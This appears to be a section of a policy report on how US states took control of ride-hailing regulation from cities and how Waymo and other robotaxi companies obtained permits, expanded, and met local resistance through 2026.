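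Some of these states left their cities a good deal of power. New York's law exempted New York City, and Pennsylvania's had separate rules for Philadelphia. Alaska and Alabama let a town ban ride-hailing but not regulate it. Illinois barred cities from being more lenient than the state, but Chicago could still be stricter. Oregon was the only state without a ride-hailing law at the end of 2018. A bill there had failed in 2017, after the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used software to avoid Portland's inspectors.

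### Why state legislatures took the issue

States took over regulating ride-hailing even though it mostly affects the streets of the city where it operates. Rosebrook argues that a new issue tends to go to whichever level of government already handles the problem its promoters describe, which she calls "functional fit". The companies and their allies presented ride-hailing as an insurance problem, and states already regulated insurance.

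There was a real insurance problem. An ordinary car policy may not cover a driver who is carrying passengers for money. In October 2014 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a largely conservative group that distributes draft laws to state legislators, circulated a ride-hailing bill that divided a driver's day into periods:

- With the app off, the driver's own policy applied.
- With the app on but no trip accepted, the driver needed a minimum level of cover.
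- With a passenger in the car, the company or the driver needed $1 million of cover.

In the spring of 2015, the ride-hailing companies and the large insurers agreed on a similar arrangement, which gave legislators a bill that both industries supported. The bill went to insurance committees rather than local government committees, so debate centred on who would pay after a crash. But the draft also defined Uber and Lyft as technology companies, exempted them from the rules for transport companies and put a state body in charge of them. Rosebrook found that all 49 state laws set insurance requirements and 42 exempted the companies from the ordinary rules for carriers.

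Airbnb, like ride-hailing, drew complaints from neighbours and an established industry, and ALEC wrote a model bill for it too. But only nine states stopped cities from banning short-term rentals, two of them only partly. Cities already controlled land use, and states mostly wanted to collect the tax. Georgia passed a ride-hailing law in 2015 while Atlanta was still working out how to update its taxi rules. On home rentals, the state held two legislative inquiries in four years and left regulation to its cities.

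Functional fit explains why legislators found the bills natural, but the companies had their own reasons to prefer state laws. Borkholder and colleagues point out that cities generally can't decide whether a driver is an employee, because state and federal law do. In 2015 Alaska's labour department told Uber to pay for workers' compensation insurance as an employer. Two years later the legislature passed a law under which the drivers were not employees. Racabi found that 32 states' ride-hailing laws had provisions on drivers' employment status, and that these provisions usually favoured the companies.

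The companies' opponents were also weaker in the state capitals. Taxi owners, drivers and disability groups had dealt with city halls for years but seldom had the same access to state legislators. In 2016, Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. A Florida state senator's staff sent the company a first draft of the bill and called it "our Uber language".

### Which states moved first

Colorado passed the first ride-hailing statute in June 2014. By the end of 2015, 26 states had one, and by June 2017, 48 did.

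Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured how long each state took to legalise ride-hailing after it arrived. States that regulated business more lightly did so sooner, plausibly because fewer industries there had protective rules to defend. Strict city taxi rules, by contrast, may have helped attract Uber in the first place, as Anil and Ellison found.

Rosebrook tested other explanations, including which party controlled the state, how much independence its cities had, whether its largest city had already acted, and whether Uber or Lyft had registered to lobby. None had a detectable effect. The lack of a party effect counts against the common idea that Republican states were mainly trying to restrain Democratic cities. Colorado's governor, for example, was a Democrat.

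The only clear predictor of whether a state had a ride-hailing law was the share of its workers in unions. The model estimated that a state with 6.8 percent of workers in unions had a 6 percent chance of having a law in 2014 and a 93 percent chance in 2016. For a state with a fifth of workers in unions, the chances were 0.6 percent and 57 percent. The result is not very robust, because union membership lost statistical significance when Rosebrook used a hazard model like the one in the studies of Uber's entry. The two studies may also have detected the same effect, since states with strong unions often regulate business more heavily.

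### Seattle's cap and New York's two attempts

A cap on cars or drivers worried the companies more than most rules did, because it limited growth directly. Uber told the president of Seattle's council that caps had "no place in this conversation". In March 2014 the city capped each company at 150 drivers on the road at once. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar spent over $1.5 million gathering 36,000 signatures to force a referendum. The mayor then negotiated a replacement law that removed the cap and provided for 200 more taxi licences over four years.

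In July 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio tried to cap ride-hailing. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed 25-minute waits, according to a news report that Rosebrook cites. Riders complained to the city, which dropped the cap.

In August 2018 the council tried again and passed a package of rules that no other American city had adopted. The package froze new ride-hailing licences for a year, created a new licence for the companies and required minimum pay for drivers, Smart Cities Dive reported.

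Between 2015 and 2018, medallion prices collapsed, the taxi drivers' alliance organised Uber drivers as well, and app trips overtook yellow-taxi trips, in July 2017. Uber drivers also stood to gain from the new package, because the limit on newcomers protected their share of the trips and the pay rule raised what they could earn. A freeze also worried riders less than it had in 2015, when Uber could warn of long waits, because the city now had so many cars and the existing fleet would stay on the road.

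New York City could also act without fear that the state would immediately overrule it. When the legislature legalised ride-hailing in the rest of the state in 2017, it left the city's powers unchanged. If the state had passed a law like Texas's, the council's vote would have had no effect.

Some New York council members worried about the cap's effect on neighbourhoods that yellow taxis had avoided and that Uber and Lyft now served. A spokesman for Chicago's mayor raised a similar concern when people there suggested a cap. De Blasio hoped other cities would follow New York, but the council speaker, Corey Johnson, warned that each city had different traffic and public transport. New York kept limits on licences long after the first year, and its taxi commission was still reviewing those limits in February 2026.

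### For and against state control

The companies' main argument for state laws was that different rules in every town created an expensive "patchwork". This is not very convincing for the companies themselves. Borkholder and colleagues note that Uber's software could change prices by neighbourhood every few minutes, so it could presumably handle a few hundred sets of rules. The argument is stronger for drivers, who may cross several city boundaries in an evening in a large metropolitan area. California had to pass a law so that drivers would need only one business licence rather than one for each place they worked.

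State laws also closed insurance gaps in places that had no rules of their own and made it harder for cities to protect taxi companies at riders' expense. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Only Government Could Oppose Ride Sharing* argues that local control doesn't entitle a city to restrict economic freedom. The Mercatus Center's *For Fairness and Innovation, Apply Same Rules to Taxis, Ride-Shares* also finds benefits in the Texas bill but calls for taxis to get the same treatment.

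Along with the power to protect taxis, cities lost other powers over ride-hailing. Portland required the companies to share detailed trip data and to provide wheelchair-accessible cars within a reasonable time, and the failed Oregon bill would have cancelled the data rule. Most state laws require little on wheelchair access, often only that a company without a suitable car refer the passenger to someone who has one. Transportation for America's *Uber and Lyft fight local control over city streets in Oregon* (2019) argues that cities must be able to manage ride-hailing as they manage other traffic. Texas left cities their general traffic rules, but those rules must treat every car alike, so cities can't use them to do much about the extra cars that ride-hailing brings.

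It is harder to say which level of government should regulate drivers' wages. New York City set minimum pay, and Seattle's council voted unanimously to let drivers bargain collectively. A state can protect many more drivers, as Washington did in 2022 when it set their pay and benefits by law, but most early state laws worked against such protections.

There is a good case for statewide insurance and a single driver's permit, but a state can adopt both without cancelling all other local rules. Borkholder and colleagues suggest a state minimum that cities may exceed, much like the one in Illinois. Although Texas legislators were elected by more people than voted in Austin, they overruled a decision Austin's voters had made on the same question a year earlier, and they did not show that the fingerprint rule had failed. Several states have since taken similar powers over robotaxis.

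### How long resistance lasted

Cities issued many bans, but few lasted. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) reports 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. In Philadelphia, inspectors ordered rides through the app and impounded the cars that came. Ten months later, Uber had more than 12,000 drivers there but still no permission to operate. It got temporary permission in the summer of 2016, and a state law followed. Pennsylvania's utility commission sought an $11.3 million fine for Uber's early operations in the rest of the state and settled for $3.5 million.

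Alaska was the last state without ride-hailing when its legislature took up the bill it passed in 2017, according to the Mercatus Center's *Alaska*. Elsewhere, opponents typically delayed ride-hailing by months or a few years and gained some influence over the terms.

Wen and colleagues studied both those terms and the speed of legalisation. They scored each state's law on four requirements that the companies opposed: fingerprints, a commercial licence, an annual inspection by a third party, and more insurance than the companies had agreed with the insurers. States where Uber had asked its riders to sign petitions were more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing at any given moment, but their rules scored about 75 percent higher for strictness. Conventional lobbying was associated with faster approval and looser rules.

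Uber may simply have asked its riders to sign petitions where legislators were already planning strict laws. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where Uber would run petitions, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They suggest that the campaigns drew attention to passengers' safety and that some riders asked for more protection than Uber wanted. The stricter rules appeared only where riders could edit the message they sent. Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of lobbyists it hired kept growing.

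## How robotaxis enter a city

Most states took control of ride-hailing from their cities only after Uber and Lyft were already operating there, but many took control of robotaxis before any cars arrived. A robotaxi company normally meets the state's rules and then tests for months before it carries the public, which is nearly the reverse of how UberX began.

Uber once tried to launch self-driving cars the way it had launched ride-hailing. In December 2016 it put them on San Francisco's streets without permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV ordered them off the road about a week later (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). Uber had been able to ignore the orders against its limousine service in 2010, but this time it owned the cars, and the DMV revoked their registrations.

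### Which government gives permission

In California, two state agencies decide whether a robotaxi company may operate. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads. It issues one permit for tests with a safety operator, another for tests without one, and a third, called a deployment permit, for regular use. The CPUC, the commission that created the TNC category in 2013, decides whether the company may carry members of the public and charge them fares. Rides under the CPUC's pilot permits must be free, so a company that wants to sell driverless trips needs deployment permits from both agencies.

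The approvals also specify where the cars may go. In mid-August 2026, the CPUC let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start in Sacramento and San Diego (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). This was the final approval Waymo needed in San Diego (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*), and the first public rides there began about two and a half weeks later. Sacramento still had no public service at the end of October, so a permit alone does not guarantee a prompt launch.

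Texas has required much less. Under a 2017 state law, a driverless car could operate if it was registered and insured, could obey traffic laws and carried a recording device. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature added a requirement that companies get authorisation from the Texas DMV to run driverless cars commercially. The agency can suspend that authorisation if the cars endanger the public. One authorisation covers the whole state, and companies mostly vouch for their own compliance.

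Florida, Tennessee and Colorado also limit what cities can require of automated cars. California's cities have hardly any more power, because the two state agencies make the decisions. The cities can speak at hearings and object to an application, but they can't refuse a licence as London did with Uber.

The federal government doesn't license robotaxi services, but manufacturers must certify that their cars meet its safety standards. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car usually complies, but one without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption, and each manufacturer can get exemptions for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised that limit and stopped states from setting their own standards for how automated cars are built and perform. States would have kept control of registration, insurance and traffic law.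 The Senate never voted on the bill. A House subcommittee approved a new bill of the same name in February 2026.

### From the first map to open service

Waymo's recent launches have followed much the same sequence. The company first maps the streets and tests with trained specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In California, it needs the first DMV permit to let the software drive during these tests. This work takes far longer than an Uber launch, which typically took a team eight weeks. Metzger's *No-mo drivers* (2026) reports that ten months after Waymo arrived in Denver, its cars were still a few weeks away from driving without a specialist.

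The specialists then leave the cars. Waymo began driverless operation in Miami in November 2025 and planned to do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks (*Safe, Routine, Ready*, Waymo, 2025). Employees usually ride first. In July 2026, for example, Waymo announced that driverless trips in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would initially be for its employees. In California, the CPUC becomes involved once members of the public ride.

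The first public riders come from a waiting list. Uber had to give away rides to attract customers in a new city, but Waymo has had more demand than it can serve, with tens of thousands of people signed up in each new city and perhaps a few dozen cars. By inviting riders in batches, it can keep waits tolerable and monitor how well the service works. In Dallas it carried nearly 150,000 people this way between February and August 2026, then let anyone with the app book a ride. The move from the first invited riders to open service took six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, but almost eight months in San Antonio, where it began in February.

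Freeways and airports tend to come last. Waymo first carried the public on freeways in California and Arizona in November 2025, five years after its Phoenix service opened (California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*). In Dallas, Waymo planned driverless freeway tests as the final step before public freeway rides, according to its *From the road* (2026). Waymo later stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July 2026, so a company may also have to pause service it has already started.

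Local governments have more say at airports, because they often own them. San Antonio's aviation department admitted Waymo to the city's airport in October 2026, although Texas bars the city from regulating robotaxis on its streets. A week later Clark County, which runs the Las Vegas airport, gave the cars dedicated pick-up zones at two terminals.

### Waymo's fifteen cities

The fleet sizes and areas below are as of 1 September 2026 and come from *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that credits Bloomberg. Most are rounded or minimum figures. Las Vegas opened later, and its area comes from Waymo. A dash in the third column means Waymo had not announced open service by the end of October.

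| City | First public riders | Open to everyone | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | October 2020 | over 500 | 350 |
| San Francisco | August 2023 (paid) | June 2024 | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | spring 2024 | November 2024 | over 900 | over 120 |
| Austin | March 2025 | March 2025, on Uber's app | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | June 2025, on Uber's app | over 200 | over 100 |
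| Miami | January 2026 | April 2026 | over 200 | 100 |
| Dallas | February 2026 | August 2026 | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | February 2026 | August 2026 | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | October 2026 | dozens | over 60 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | April 2026 | over 50 | 60 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | June 2026 | over 100 | 60 |
| Denver | 1 September 2026 | – | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | 1 September 2026 | October 2026 | dozens | 50 |
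| Tampa | 1 September 2026 | October 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Las Vegas | 14 September 2026 | – | not given | 24 |

Waymo counted 14 cities after its launches on 1 September (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). This fits the earlier record. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) counted ten in February, Nashville became the eleventh in April, and Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14. Herger's text gave 13 metropolitan areas, but this is a slip, and the table in the same post listed 14.

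Las Vegas brought Waymo's total to fifteen. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) gives the total as sixteen, apparently because it lists San José separately from San Francisco. Waymo announced no more city launches by the end of October, but it enlarged five existing service areas.

Those enlargements added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within about a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The areas in the table add up to about 1,600 square miles, so Waymo's territory grew by around 15 percent without entering a new city. The added area was five times the size of Houston's launch area.

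The minimum fleet figures add up to 3,600 cars, not counting the cities listed as having "dozens", and Herger puts the total at 3,800 or more. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reports about 4,000 cars in May, citing federal safety filings.

### Why UberX spread so much faster

UberX reached about 90 percent of 208 American markets in two years. Waymo took nearly six years to reach fifteen cities. It opened the first five between October 2020 and June 2025, and the other ten in the first nine months of 2026.

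Much of the gap exists because Uber's drivers supplied their own cars. If a robotaxi costs $100,000 with its sensors and computers, a company would pay $10 million for a hundred of them, nearly as much as Uber raised in early 2011 for its first expansion. It would also need a depot and chargers. By 2015 Uber had 45,000 drivers in Massachusetts alone, over ten times the number of cars in Waymo's entire American fleet. Many of those drivers worked only a few hours a week, so the difference in cars on the road at any one time was smaller.

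The number of cars also limits how large an area a company can serve well. Houston had about 50 Waymo cars in 50 square miles. If half of them are idle and spread evenly, the nearest one, driving at 20 km/h, takes a little over four minutes to reach a rider. If the same cars covered 250 square miles, it would take nearly ten minutes. Waymo therefore has a reason to start with a small area and expand it as it adds cars.

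A fleet of human drivers also grows when demand does. On a rainy Friday evening, surge pricing brings out drivers who would otherwise stay home. A robotaxi company has only the cars it has bought. If it buys enough for Friday evening, many of them will sit idle on Tuesday morning.

A robotaxi company also has to test its driving system in each new city and each new kind of car. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its software in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist present, although the same generation of software already drove another car model without a specialist. UberX didn't need this testing because its drivers already knew how to drive, and many knew the city.

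Robotaxi companies have one advantage in expanding, because they can truck spare cars to another city and what their software learns in Phoenix can improve its driving in Tampa. This may partly explain how Waymo opened four cities on one day in February 2026. At its 2026 pace of roughly one city a month, Waymo would still expand far more slowly than Uber, which opened 43 markets in August 2014.

### What explains the order of cities

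Uber went first to places where many well-paid people lived close together. Market size partly explains Waymo's choices too. Waymo serves six of the ten largest American metropolitan areas: Los Angeles, Dallas, Houston, Atlanta, Miami and Phoenix. But size doesn't explain the order well. In Texas, Waymo opened first in Austin, almost a year before Dallas and Houston, which are each about three times as large. It also opened in Orlando before the larger Tampa area.

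Density is an even worse predictor of where robotaxis operate. Phoenix, Houston and Orlando have them, although all three are spread out, with wide roads and few subway riders. Waymo serves dense San Francisco, but it still doesn't serve most of the densest big American cities.

Strict taxi rules may have drawn Uber to some cities, but they don't seem to affect where robotaxis launch. Waymo's first city was Phoenix, which let any qualified operator run taxis. Its third was Los Angeles, which had some of the strictest rules in Anil and Ellison's study. The rules may matter less now because most people who can't find a taxi can call an Uber instead.

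State law and climate fit the list much better. All fifteen cities are in eight states that allow driverless passenger services, and in the first eleven snow is rare. These two explanations are hard to separate, because many of the states that welcomed driverless cars early are warm. A few cities help:

- Michigan legalised driverless cars in 2016, but Waymo's driverless tests in Detroit started only in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026). The law can't have been the main obstacle there, and winter is a plausible one.
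- Washington, D.C., has milder winters than Denver, and Waymo had hoped to open there in 2026. That summer the city was still considering a bill to allow robotaxis, so the law was holding Waymo back.
- Denver gets plenty of snow, and Waymo opened there after about a year of tests. Cold weather may therefore delay a launch without preventing it. Denver's public service has not yet been through a full winter.

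Fifteen cities are too few to estimate how much each cause matters, as Anil and Ellison did for Uber using 250. Where a company launches also depends on its own convenience. Waymo is based near San Francisco and had tested for years there and in Phoenix, and Uber's app gave it ready customers in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo serves four of the first ten cities that Uber entered: San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego and Atlanta. The other six, New York, Seattle, Chicago, Boston, Washington and Philadelphia, were all on Waymo's list of current and possible future cities in June 2026, so the company evidently wants to serve them. Waymo began tests in New York in 2025 under a permit that required a specialist at the wheel. New York was Uber's second city, entered eleven months after its launch, but it may be among the last big American cities that Waymo serves.

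### Rides and empty miles in California

California requires robotaxi companies to report their rides and mileage, so its figures are unusually detailed. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was a record and 50 percent more than a year earlier. But July and August were slow, so the third quarter's total of 4.08 million rides was 3 percent below the second quarter's.

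These numbers cast doubt on Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month nationally, which assumes 1.4 million in the Bay Area alone. By Hubbard's figures, all of California averaged fewer than 1.3 million a month in July and August. In September, Waymo's 2,100 or more cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles would each have averaged at most about 24 rides a day. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, a fleet of 4,000 would provide nearly 3 million rides a month.

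Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18 percent more than in the second, even though they carried slightly fewer passengers. They had no passenger aboard for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent in the second quarter. The cars drove an average of 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 of them with a passenger.

If e is the share of miles driven empty, then

miles driven per passenger mile = 1/(1 − e)

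At 41.1 percent, each mile of useful travel took 1.70 miles of driving. Three months later, at 47.9 percent, it took 1.92 miles, about 13 percent more. By the figures given earlier, human ride-hailing drivers drove about 1.25 miles for each useful mile in San Francisco and 2 in New York. These comparisons are loose because the figures cover different years and areas, and those for human drivers may leave out their trips from home.

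Empty cars take up as much road as full ones, so a robotaxi that replaces an Uber trip could add to congestion if it drives farther between passengers. The company also pays for the electricity, wear and remote help on each empty mile. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about 4.9 times per thousand miles. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so more driving meant more assistance even without more rides.

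Hubbard suggests three possible causes: the fleet grew faster than demand, Waymo was using cars to prepare for new territory, or it spread its cars less efficiently while freeway service was returning. The first fits the slow July and August, and the second fits the CPUC's approval in August, after which Waymo reported on 18 counties instead of five. The freeway explanation is weaker, because the pause also covered at least a month of the second quarter, when the empty share was much lower. If expansion is the main cause, the empty share should fall once the new areas have riders. A persistent surplus of cars would be more worrying for city traffic, though Waymo could reduce the empty mileage by parking idle cars.

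### Tesla, Zoox and Uber's partners

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, so those were not yet robotaxi rides. Tesla relies on cameras and does much less detailed mapping than Waymo, which may let it cover new territory faster. By October 2026 its service area in Houston was about 250 square miles, according to Lambert, compared with 50 for Waymo the month before. Service area is a poor measure of how easily riders can get a car, though. With the same number of idle cars in Houston as Waymo, Tesla would take more than twice as long to pick up riders.

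Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its own vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, so it needs federal exemptions as well as state permission. Riders in Las Vegas could reportedly start booking its cars through Uber in November 2026.

Uber stopped developing its own self-driving cars after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and now works with more than 30 companies. Yildirim (2026) reported in *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'* that Uber offered self-driving cars in seven cities in August 2026 and hoped to offer them in as many as 15 by the end of the year. Uber's counts may include cars with safety operators, so they aren't directly comparable with Waymo's 15.

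Two of these partnerships are at very different stages. Hyundai-owned Motional began serving Uber's customers in Las Vegas without anyone at the wheel at the start of December (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). The other partnership, which uses Lucid's electric cars and Nuro's driving software, began driverless tests in Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities in November 2026 but has not yet carried a public rider without a driver. Employees will be among the first to ride, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in early 2027, with Houston as the next city. They plan to deploy at least 35,000 vehicles, almost nine times Waymo's current fleet.

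Uber's network of human drivers should help robotaxis enter a city. A partner could supply robotaxis for the steady demand, and people in their own cars could cover busy evenings, so nobody would have to buy a fleet large enough for peak demand. Human drivers would also serve riders whose destinations robotaxis couldn't reach. But Uber has had to take on some of the costs it once left to its drivers. It has invested $500 million in Lucid and expects to commit over $10 billion to self-driving cars in the coming years.

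Waymo seems to need Uber less than it did. It plans to end their arrangement in Austin and Atlanta and offer rides there through its own app from January 2028, according to Maxwell.

### China and London

The largest test outside the United States has been in China, where Baidu runs a robotaxi service in several cities. According to *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026), Wuhan was the first with continuous full-scale operation, and Baidu subsidised fares there to about a third of the taxi price. The discount was only 13 percent on a sample trip in the paper's survey, which used prices from the apps. The 4.7-kilometre evening ride cost 10.42 yuan by robotaxi and 12 yuan by taxi or ride-hailing. The robotaxi arrived a minute sooner but took two minutes longer to make the trip. Low introductory prices also helped Uber win riders, so the popularity of robotaxis at subsidised fares is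 weak evidence of what people would pay later.

London has gone more slowly. Wayve, a British company working with Uber, won a permit there in August 2026, but for a service with supervised cars. Technical or regulatory delays made Wayve, Waymo and Baidu unlikely to offer the public driverless rides in the city that year, according to Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. Waymo has also announced plans for Tokyo, Munich, Singapore, Madrid and Toronto. It announced the Toronto plans by October 2026 and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

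## Why some cities resist robotaxis

Opponents of robotaxis can often act before the first ride because the companies mostly wait for permission, whereas Uber's opponents usually had to remove a service people were already using. In 2026, New York and Washington, D.C., stayed closed to Waymo. San Diego's city council objected unanimously, but the state decides whether robotaxis can operate there, and the cars kept running.

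The arguments have also changed since the 2010s, when councils' debates over ride-hailing were mostly about insurance, background checks and fairness to taxis, and hardly touched on drivers' pay. In 2026 the main question is whether people who drive for a living will still have work.

### New York

In her January 2026 budget, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots everywhere in New York State except New York City. She withdrew the plan a month later after an outcry, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). Popa blames Waymo's exclusion from the city on Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the unions and, above all, the taxi lobby.

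Opponents in New York City fought the plan even though it left the city out, probably because they doubted that the exemption would last. Once robotaxis were carrying passengers in Buffalo or Albany, a later legislature could have extended the law to the city by deleting a few words.

Taxi owners have reason to resist robotaxis, which would compete with them when medallions already sell for a fraction of their 2014 price (about $115,000 in late 2025). The city could also have to pay if robotaxis pushed owners into default, because it guaranteed the loans it helped them renegotiate.

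In *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, Sayers (2026) gives more weight to the drivers and calls support for local workers the core reason for the city's position. Mamdani has said he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when he decides on rules for self-driving cars, which is a much weaker commitment than a permanent ban.

New York was still not among Waymo's fifteen cities in mid-November. Justin Kintz, Waymo's head of public policy, had said in June that some governments "will take more time than others".

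### Washington, D.C.

In July 2026, Washington, D.C.'s council took up a bill to allow driverless cars, including robotaxis (WTOP News, *Future of driverless vehicles, robotaxis to be debated by DC Council*, 2026). Waymo had already been making its case to residents, including in a public conversation it held at the start of that month with The Washington Informer, a Black-owned local newspaper. *Waymo, The Informer Conduct Conversation About Autonomous Vehicles* (Collins, 2026), the newspaper's account of the event, describes the technology as a source of jobs and a help to underserved communities. Uber had won support on similar grounds in 2012, because taxi drivers were notorious for driving past Black passengers.

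In October Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, opposed passing the bill that year. In a statement published by the local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *JLG*, she wrote that the city faced a jobs crisis and that rushing to legalise the cars was irresponsible when AI was expected to displace workers.

The council's transport and environment committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes the result as both a failure and a delay, and names job losses and public safety as the points in dispute. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a member can introduce a new bill next year. But a new bill would probably reach a mayor who opposed rushing the last one.

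### Minneapolis and the human monitor

Waymo has been testing cars in Minneapolis since last winter with people behind the wheel. Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars. Legislators from both parties agreed in the spring of 2026 that the state needed one, but they disagreed about how safe the cars were and how they would affect the local economy, and the bill failed.

Progressives on the city council then wrote their own ordinance, which would have required every self-driving car carrying paying passengers to have a licensed driver in the driver's seat, paid at least the minimum wage. Companies would also have needed a city licence. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, Robin Wonsley, who wanted to make sure technological progress did not displace workers.

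By requiring a monitor in the driver's seat, the rule would have removed most of the reason to build a robotaxi. If the monitor earns $16 an hour and the car runs 16 hours a day, the wages come to $256 a day. At 24 rides a day, about the most that Waymo's cars average in California, that adds nearly $11 to the cost of each ride. Uber has to pay a driver too, but its drivers supply their own cars, while Waymo would have to pay for both the monitor and a much more expensive car.

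The council approved the ordinance on 1 October and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. Frey explained the decision on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). MPR News had already quoted his office calling the measure "a back door ban" and warning that it would tempt the state to overrule the city. The state had done so before, replacing the city's minimum pay rates for Uber and Lyft drivers with its own after the council overrode Frey's veto of them in 2024.

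On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override the new veto, short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that the sponsors promised to try again. That week neighbouring St. Paul took a gentler approach and told its planning commission to study safety, data-sharing and protections for workers.

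Supporters of the ordinance had a better argument for its timing than for requiring a paid monitor in every car. The rules would not have taken effect until October 2027, so the council could have revised them as it learned more about safety and job losses. A temporary permit requirement would have given the council the same time without requiring monitors. But councils that wait to regulate until the cars are popular may lose much of their bargaining power, as many did with Uber.

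### San Diego

San Diego's campaign began well before Waymo carried anyone there. In January 2026, the board of the Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the area's buses and trolleys, considered asking the governor and legislature to restore local control, including the right of communities to vote on whether the cars could operate (Times of San Diego, 2026). It also considered filing protests with the two state regulators and trying to keep driverless cars from serving the airport. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who chaired the taxi advisory committee, said that no corporation should be able to replace people with machines just to raise its profits.

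Despite the protests, the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that regulates passenger service, approved Waymo's plan for a larger service area on 14 August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego on 1 September.

Two weeks later Elo-Rivera and another council member, Marni von Wilpert, joined transport workers and union leaders in arguing for a slower rollout, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). The council unanimously passed a resolution the same day. It urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars could operate, as Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports. The resolution was only a request, and in October Waymo opened its San Diego service to everyone.

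Other Californian cities had asked for the same thing. In 2024, San Francisco passed a resolution supporting Senate Bill 915, which would have let local governments regulate self-driving cars but did not become law. The Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many professional drivers, praised the city for the resolution. The head of Los Angeles's transport department recommended that the city council support local control (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*). These are California's three best-known robotaxi markets, so lack of experience with the cars doesn't explain the demand.

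San Diego officials renewed their call for local control of driverless vehicles in November, after a Waymo incident at a trolley station and a state order that took the company's cars off freeways (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

### Boston and Cambridge

In 2024 Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form unions, which put them in an unusually good position to organise. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would have required a study of self-driving cars and put a human operator in each one, much like the later rule in Minneapolis.

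In October 2026, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge. Several groups also warned a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). Cambridge had no public robotaxi service by mid-November.

The unions could persuade Cambridge only for the state to make the decision, as it did with ride-hailing.

### Lost driving jobs

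At the Minneapolis hearing in September, Abdurshad Mohammed, an Uber and Lyft driver, said that he worried about Waymo and Tesla replacing drivers, and that his earnings paid for his family's rent, groceries and petrol (MPR News, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*, 2026).

By a rough calculation, Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars could do the work of some 11,000 full-time drivers. A driver who makes 12 trips a day, five days a week, makes 60 trips a week, while a robotaxi that averages 24 trips a day makes 168, nearly three times as many. The estimate is too high if many robotaxi trips would not have happened otherwise. But because many people drive only part-time, more than 11,000 people could lose some income.

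When Uber arrived, taxi drivers could switch to driving for it, which is probably one reason their average earnings fell by only about 10 percent. If robotaxis take over most app trips, drivers won't have that option, and other driving jobs may be shrinking too.

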